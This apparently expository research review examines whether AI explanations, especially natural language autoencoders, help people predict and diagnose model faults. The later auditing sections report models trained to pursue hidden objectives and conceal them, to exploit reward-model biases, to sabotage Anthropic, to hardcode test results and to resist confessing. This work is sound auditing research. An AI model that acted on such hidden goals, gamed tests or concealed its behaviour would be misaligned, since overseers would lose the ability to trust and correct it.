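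A convincing explanation can be useless for prediction. In one case, Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for the network's positive verdict on a film review. The altered review said "teary" instead. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't show what the network would do without the word. An explanation that the refund model refuses customers who write "3/5" would have the same gap, because the engineer still wouldn't know what the model does with "3 May".

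Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that showing people the same items twice, always with explanations the second time, creates learning effects. They are right, but practice should make explanations look more helpful than they are, so the objection casts more doubt on the two positive results than on the many weak ones.

### Faithfulness scores and human predictions

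Colin and colleagues then tested whether an automatic score predicts how much explanations help people. Their explanations were heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's answer. The usual automatic score for heatmaps is faithfulness. To compute it, a program removes the highlighted pixels, starting with the most important, and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. Like FVE, faithfulness compares an explanation with the model and involves no reader.

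The study recruited 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the checks on attention and cooperation. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps, and did this three times. They could look back at the examples during the test. Hase and Bansal's students could not, and had found this difficult. About 30 people per condition made about 630 predictions for each kind of heatmap. Testing each method on each task cost only about $50.

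The score, called Utility, is the ratio

accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

averaged over the three rounds. A score of 1 therefore means no benefit. The tasks were to predict a classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, one that distinguished two families of leaves, and one that often confused two species of fox.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
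|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The uninformative heatmap, which highlights eye-catching parts of the image without using the classifier, barely affected participants' accuracy. The improvements with other heatmaps were therefore not just due to having something extra to look at. Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad clearly helped with the huskies, and Saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients with the leaves. None of the heatmaps helped with the foxes.

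Faithfulness did not predict these results. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful, and overall the relationship between faithfulness and usefulness was weak and possibly negative. Six methods are too few to establish that greater faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but choosing a method by its faithfulness score would have risked picking one that helped people less.

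Colin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not which features it detects there. If the heatmaps highlight the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which ear shape indicates which species. Across tasks and methods, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike.

### Predicting the model and doing the job

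The engineer's job is to repair the model, and predicting its decisions is only a step towards that. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations that help people predict an AI's answers also help them make their own decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, each with a simulated AI's judgment of whether the fat content was above a given percentage. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

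One kind of explanation showed four meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized. In the prediction experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer from the explanation. In the decision experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves. Most of them saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, some saw only the recommendation, and some had no help.

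| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Accuracy of own decision when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Accuracy of own decision when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred after predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred after making own decisions | 37% | 63% |

Showing people similar meals helped them notice the AI's mistakes much more than listing ingredients did, but neither the prediction test nor people's preferences showed this. People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the lists of ingredients, even though the lists left them more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

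Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. In another study, 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as participants had in the prediction experiment. Having to talk probably made them examine the explanations more closely. A team that asks engineers to justify every prediction could therefore overestimate how carefully they would read NLA descriptions at work.

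The researchers wrote the explanations for a simulated AI and tested only two kinds, so their results may not hold for other explanations. The size of the benefit also depends on the comparison. People with explanations made the right decision 74% of the time, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations and 46% for people with no help. But someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right about 75% of the time.

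### From heatmaps to descriptions of activations

The explanations in these three studies were mostly highlighted inputs, similar examples or rules that accounted for a model's output, and none were text about activations. The lessons about control groups, leaks and sample size apply to any explanation, because they concern participants and statistics. The specific results apply much less directly. They show that ratings, faithfulness scores and even prediction tests can fail as proxies, but reconstruction fidelity is a different score and might do better.

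An NLA description could help where a heatmap doesn't, because it can specify that the model treats the date as 5 March, while a heatmap can only highlight "3/5". Colin and colleagues found that heatmaps lack this kind of information. But an NLA description could also hurt by containing a made-up customer name or quotation, which a heatmap can't.

There appears to be no published study in which people read descriptions of activations, from an NLA or a similar method, and then predicted the model's behavior, so there is no direct evidence on whether higher reconstruction scores go with better human predictions. The lack of human tests is typical of the field. In the literature survey in *Position* (2026), only 11% of machine-learning papers on explainability included user studies, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where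 user studies are more common.

### Recent studies with human readers

The closest recent study, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026), examined features of sparse autoencoders for image models. People described what activates a feature and then predicted its activation on other images, taking both of GPT-4's roles in the simulation test. The analysis covered 16 participants and two features, one for branches and one for water.

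Most participants identified the concepts correctly but still found the activations hard to predict. The average correlation between their predictions and the real values was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for a language model that worked from captions of the image patches. Across 14 images, people's scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with a wide 95% interval of 0.13 to 0.87.

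The study also compared reconstruction with simulation scores for 27 autoencoders, using a language model in place of the people. All of them reconstructed the image model's activations well, explaining 89% to 99% of the variation, yet their average simulation scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The autoencoder with the worst reconstruction had the second-best simulation score. Good reconstruction evidently doesn't guarantee features that are easy to describe. Reconstruction quality might still distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones over a wider range, and poor captions may explain some of the low simulation scores. The autoencoders also reconstructed activations from the features' numerical values, so these results don't test how well text preserves an activation.

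Other studies come less close to a prediction test:

- Crowdsourced evaluations of neuron labels, including *Beyond Top Activations*, ask whether a label fits a neuron's activity and not what the whole model will do.
- In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026), 15 online workers read descriptions of a model's objectives, with scoring instructions and examples, and made 400 judgments of how well responses met them. Their scores had a correlation of 0.50 with a model's. The descriptions were therefore partly usable by people, but the workers didn't predict the behavior of a model they were trying to understand.
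- Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, gave five PhD students half an hour to explore the features of a news classifier. They measured opinions and not accuracy, and had no control group. The students often wanted to see whole articles, because the short excerpts didn't show enough context to make sense of a feature.
- Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, let people without expertise move activations from one text to another and watch the output change. A comparison with another teaching tool, with 61 participants, was inconclusive about what people had learned.
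- The user study in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) collected subjective ratings after short sessions.

Human teams have also used interpretability tools to audit models, but their task was to find a fault.

### Confidence without accuracy

NLA descriptions are fluent and full of specific details, many of them false. If readers treat fluency as a sign of reliability, the descriptions could make them more confident without making them more accurate.

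Hong and Roth tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its own answers helped people predict its answers to related questions. With the explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose by only two percentage points. The phase with explanations came second, so some of the added confidence may have come from practice.

Participants' written reasons help explain the gap. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one participant read that only eligible students get free school lunches, and could then predict GPT-4's answer about whether few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. In cases like this,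 people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction. NLA descriptions may have the same problem, since those in the CHIVE experiments almost never stated which part of a prompt caused the model's behavior.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites similar evidence from a neuroradiology study, in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to its recommendations even when these were wrong. It also cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without judging its content.

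Participants in the user study in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) read explanations of why certain words led a classifier to label a hotel review as fake. They examined the explanations carefully, but tended to accept those that matched their own ideas about fake reviews.

That habit is reasonable when a model thinks as people do, but it works badly for finding a model's mistakes. Suppose the model reads the purchase date 3/5 as 5 March, while the engineer reads it as 3 May. The engineer may dismiss a true description of the model's mistake as an NLA's invention because the mistake is so strange. The engineer may then believe a false description in which the model considers the photograph of the crack unconvincing, even though the customer never sent a photograph.

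Letting people test a claim may help more than making its wording clearer. In *From Attribution to Action* (2026), eight participants first read explanations of a model's components and later changed the components' strength themselves. At first, two said they strongly trusted the explanations because they seemed plausible and coherent. Once the participants could intervene, six based their trust on how the model responded. Four called the written descriptions of components confusing, while seven valued the example images. Everyone read first and intervened second, so the change in trust may have had other causes.

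Researchers could measure overtrust in NLA descriptions directly by falsifying one important claim in some of them. Readers who use the descriptions well should predict less accurately when the false claim matters to the prediction, and careful readers who can check the claim against the message should also become less confident. If accuracy falls but confidence stays high, readers are trusting the descriptions too much.

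## Testing explanations by whether they help find a fault

An engineer who can predict which refunds the shop's model will refuse may still not know what to repair. In the test closest to the engineer's job, researchers give investigators a faulty model, vary the tools they can use, and count correct diagnoses. The researchers usually plant the fault themselves so that they know the right answer.

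*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two ways to test whether explanations help people find a model's fault. In one, people see the predictions of a model with a known bug, with or without explanations, and have to identify the model's wrong reasons and say whether they would trust it. In the other, they choose which of two models they prefer, where both are about equally accurate but only one has the bug.

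The shop's supplier could prepare 20 faulty copies of the refund model that read 3/5 as 5 March and 20 sound copies that read it as 3 May, then give them to engineers with and without NLA descriptions. The sound copies are necessary because an engineer who always blamed the dates would diagnose all 20 faulty copies correctly, and only the 20 false alarms would show that the engineer couldn't tell the two kinds apart. The supplier would also have to decide in advance whether "something is wrong with the dates" counts as a diagnosis or whether the engineer has to name the American format.

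### People looking for a shortcut

Models often learn shortcuts, which are patterns that happen to go with the right answer in the training data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling programs that recognize animals. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the breeds a program had predicted, and heatmaps, then rated how likely they were to recommend the program for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One program relied on the background instead of the dog.

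The heatmaps can reveal this fault. In a companion experiment with images of birds and dogs, the three heatmap methods that the testers used scored 0.83 to 0.85 for similarity to a map of the background, where 1 means identical. Most testers also noticed that the heatmaps didn't highlight the part of the image they expected. Yet the faulty program's median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method, and some testers still recommended it. Testers were much more firmly against a program whose training photographs had wrong labels (medians of 1, 2 and 1), but mainly because they could see its wrong predictions.

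The testers might have done better if they had known what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned one randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts, such as a tag added to the image, and gave the other group no warning.

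The study compared three kinds of explanation with predictions alone. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps. TCAV measures how strongly a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction. Influence functions find the training images that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Faulty program, no warning | Faulty program, warning | Sound program, no warning | Sound program, warning |
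|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

A useful explanation should lower the faulty program's rating without changing the sound program's. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV did this slightly. But a rating of 3 is only the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led these people to reject the faulty program. Influence functions lowered both ratings, which looks like general caution.

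Only TCAV combined with a warning brought the faulty program down to 2, and TCAV works only if the user already suspects the right concept. The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag even when the program ignored it. An NLA's descriptions don't require the engineer to name a suspect in advance, so they could help with the unsolved problem of finding unexpected faults, if their false claims don't cause too many false alarms.

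### The auditing game

In an auditing game, investigators look for a fault in a model without knowing what kind of fault it is. In the best-known one, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), teams of people had to find the hidden objective a model had been trained to pursue. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. Their tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

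The game is rare evidence that people can find a hidden fault with the help of a model's internals. But four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it. Even if the teams had been interchangeable, three successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Researchers also can't repeat the game with the same people, because they now know the answer.

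Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore turned the game into a test for language-model agents, which can start fresh each time. Their agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose training data lacked the documents about the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the first autoencoder worked partly as an elaborate way to search for documents that gave the objective away.

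*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide their behavior. The result supports the auditing procedure as a whole, but it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

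### Anthropic's audit with NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same game to test NLAs. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that tailors its answers to score highly with its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. It had first learned from documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly common to all reward models, such as higher scores for chocolate in recipes and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

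The NLA started from copies of this altered model, as it would in an audit of a real one. Its training texts didn't include the Oxford documents, but the copies had already learned from them. The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on general text at the same layer, just before the middle of the model.

The investigator was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no information about the original game. Depending on the run, it could talk to the target, read NLA descriptions, inspect autoencoder features or search the training data. It then wrote a report on the root cause of the target's behavior and as many resulting behaviors as it could find.

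Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, and noticing the chocolate wasn't enough. The researchers thought an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to the grading rules to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rules until Opus's grades agreed with theirs, and then froze the rules. The clause is reasonable, but it favors the kind of evidence that an NLA supplies. Agreement on those 22 reports is not an independent check, because the researchers tuned the rules on them.

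With only conversation and the NLA, the investigator could find the root cause, a result Anthropic hadn't reliably seen with earlier tools. In a typical successful run, it got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the reply, and found some that described this as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

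The NLA also raised the success rate when the investigator could search all the training data, but not when it could search only the pretraining data, which contained the Oxford documents. With only the pretraining data, the investigator often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. With all the data, the investigator did worse because it expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched the data from that stage. Part of the NLA's measured benefit therefore came from compensating for a poor search strategy.

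The NLA mainly helped the investigator connect a bias it had already noticed to the common cause. The equivalent at the shop would be helping an engineer with many strange refusals see that they all involve dates. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of individual biases found.

### The choice of layer

NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the target model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An investigator using one of them would have read about the chocolate without learning the reason for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues knew which layer to use because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have no such work to rely on. The auditor couldn't use FVE to choose the layer either, because it measures how well descriptions preserve the activations at one layer, whether or not that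 layer contains the answer.

The difference between layers is also evidence about where the NLA got its information. The verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it might detect chocolate in an activation and add the Oxford study from its own training, much as the verbalizers tested by Li and colleagues added facts of their own. But the NLA for the later layer had presumably learned the same facts and didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activations mattered. If the verbalizer did add the link to reward models itself, the description would still reveal something the target had learned, but it would be weak evidence about why the target added chocolate.

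Mentions of reward models generally became more frequent as the NLA trained, with an unexplained spike about halfway through. FVE rose much more smoothly, so it would not have revealed the spike.

### A fault that nobody planted

The wrong-language replies from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 are a more realistic case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied five conversations in which the model answered an English prompt in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. They searched the descriptions for language names. The name of the reply's language appeared well before the model wrote anything in that language, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

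The model seemed to reply in Russian because of the user's supposed native language, not because the user had mentioned vodka. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the vodka did, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The apparent link to native language led the researchers to suspect, and later find, the training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

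This was a debugging success on a fault that arose in the ordinary development of a major model, and the diagnosis pointed to something the developers could repair. Finding the predicted data strongly supports the diagnosis, but the decisive test would be to retrain the model without that data and see whether the switching stops.

The case had no control group, so it can't show how much the NLA helped. Another team might have found the data just as quickly by reading the conversations, and the older Claude models that Karvonen and colleagues tested often guessed the cause from the behavior alone. But the early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to pursue this cause first. Case studies also tend to leave out investigations in which the descriptions didn't help.

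The NLA played a supporting role in two other cases from the same work. In one, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and ignored the tool. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features contribute to an output. In the other case, the model kept answering 48 although its own calculations came to 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized math problems with wrong answers, and they used the NLA to investigate that suspicion.

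### AuditBench

Results from one altered model may not hold for others, so AuditBench has 56, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of each behavior. They taught it with either example conversations or made-up documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by a stronger method that also penalized confessions.

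The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten predictions and succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous, since an investigator with a 10% chance on each of ten independent guesses would succeed 65% of the time. But the same rule applied to every tool, so the comparison between tools is fair. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 per model.

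| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

All but the last of these are black-box tools, which don't require access to the model's internals. Text completion has the target continue a plain text instead of answering a user. User sampling has the target write the user's next message, and prefilling sets the first words of the target's answer. In the scaffolded versions, another model writes and runs many varied prompts. Petri is an auditing program that tries scenarios on the target and records the conversations.

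White-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed results. With the weaker training against confession, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models taught with documents and made almost no difference on models taught with conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on conversation-trained ones.

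The tools' results varied much more on individual behaviors. One model is skeptical of AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. In the document-trained version with weaker training against confession, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and text completion. No white-box tool helped with the model that is nice to Anthropic researchers. Scaffolded user sampling helped because the target wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing users from different companies.

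AuditBench appeared in February 2026, about three months before Anthropic's NLAs, and did not test them. Of the tools it tested, activation oracles are the most similar to NLAs, but they answer specific questions, so their results are only a rough guide to how well NLAs would perform.

### From evidence to diagnosis

Running the investigator for every small design change would have cost too much, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools with a quicker check, in which a model judged whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behavior. Tools that did well on such checks didn't always help the investigator. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

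Investigators often underused a good tool. They never tried unscaffolded text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Investigators with the unscaffolded version succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviors that the scaffolded version reliably exposed in document-trained models.

Noisy tools also distracted investigators from better ideas. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the target model about a third as often as those who had only chat, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from Petri. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have, which sent investigators after false leads. Invented details in NLA descriptions could waste an engineer's time in the same way.

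The investigator didn't always reach the right hypothesis, even with relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model gets peppier as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator misread it as sycophancy.

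The success rates of successive steps multiply. Suppose that for 80% of the shop's wrongful refusals, the NLA produces a description that gives the purchase date as 5 March. If the engineer opens that description half of the time, and recognizes its significance in half of those cases, the descriptions lead to a diagnosis in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% of cases. An NLA that always mentioned the misread date would raise this only to 25%. Directing the engineer to the right description every time would raise it to 40%.

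Choosing the right descriptions may not require much computation. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to choose token positions using the structure of the chat, such as who is speaking. They counted a success when at least one chosen description was about the threat under audit. On three of their four datasets, describing 5% of the positions achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them. However, the program learned from examples labeled for the particular threat, so an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong would have more trouble.

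### Planted and natural faults

NLAs, activation oracles and sparse autoencoders have all helped in auditing games, but none improved predictions of natural behavior in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues say the results differ because planted faults often leave foreign concepts in the activations, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place.

Torrielli and colleagues applied NLAs to 12 models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The NLAs had never trained on these altered models. Their descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. At positions where the text was identical for models with different secrets, the descriptions named the right word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time. The word could only have come from the activations, and it recurred so often that an attentive reader would probably notice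 it.

A natural fault is usually harder to notice because its cause is already in the prompt. Descriptions of the kettle complaint would probably mention a date and a refusal even if the refund model worked correctly.

The language-switching fault was natural, but the idea of a Russian user was almost as foreign to the English prompt as "moon" was to the prompts in the secret-word experiment. Descriptions may therefore help most when the model has added something to what it read, whether or not anyone planted the fault. In the shop case, "5 March" would be such an addition, because the customer wrote only "3/5". Researchers could test this by sorting natural faults according to whether the model's error introduces something that the prompt lacks.

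The two kinds of test differ in the task as well as the type of fault, since investigators in an auditing game have to find the cause themselves and CHIVE's predictor doesn't. A fair comparison would set the same task for planted and natural faults.

The method used to plant a quirk matters too. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also used distillation, training further models to imitate the outputs of the altered ones.

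On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. The most realistic of the seven methods put the quirk in part of the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, and the oracles identified it in those models only 10.8% of the time on average. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data, a common way to make a planted fault more realistic, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, it clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and left it about the same four times.

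The models had about a billion parameters, and the study didn't test NLAs. But if natural faults resemble the quirks produced by the more realistic training, most auditing games make interpretability tools look better than they are. The strongest results also generally required the original model for comparison, and the shop has no earlier version of its refund model that reads dates correctly.

### What a correct diagnosis validates

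A correct diagnosis depends on the investigator and the task as well as the tool, so success rates do not measure the quality of the tool alone. In AuditBench, scaffolding raised the success rate with text completion from about 35% to 58% without changing the underlying technique. In Anthropic's audit, the NLA's benefit disappeared when the investigator could search only the pretraining data.

To find out whether better reconstruction leads to more diagnoses, researchers could compare checkpoints with different FVEs, using the same investigators and faults for each. The faults should include several planted in different ways, and the investigators should include working engineers.

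For natural faults, researchers could also count how many experiments an investigator needs to find the cause. An NLA that cut the usual 10 to 15 edits in CHIVE to five would be useful even if its descriptions never stated the cause outright.
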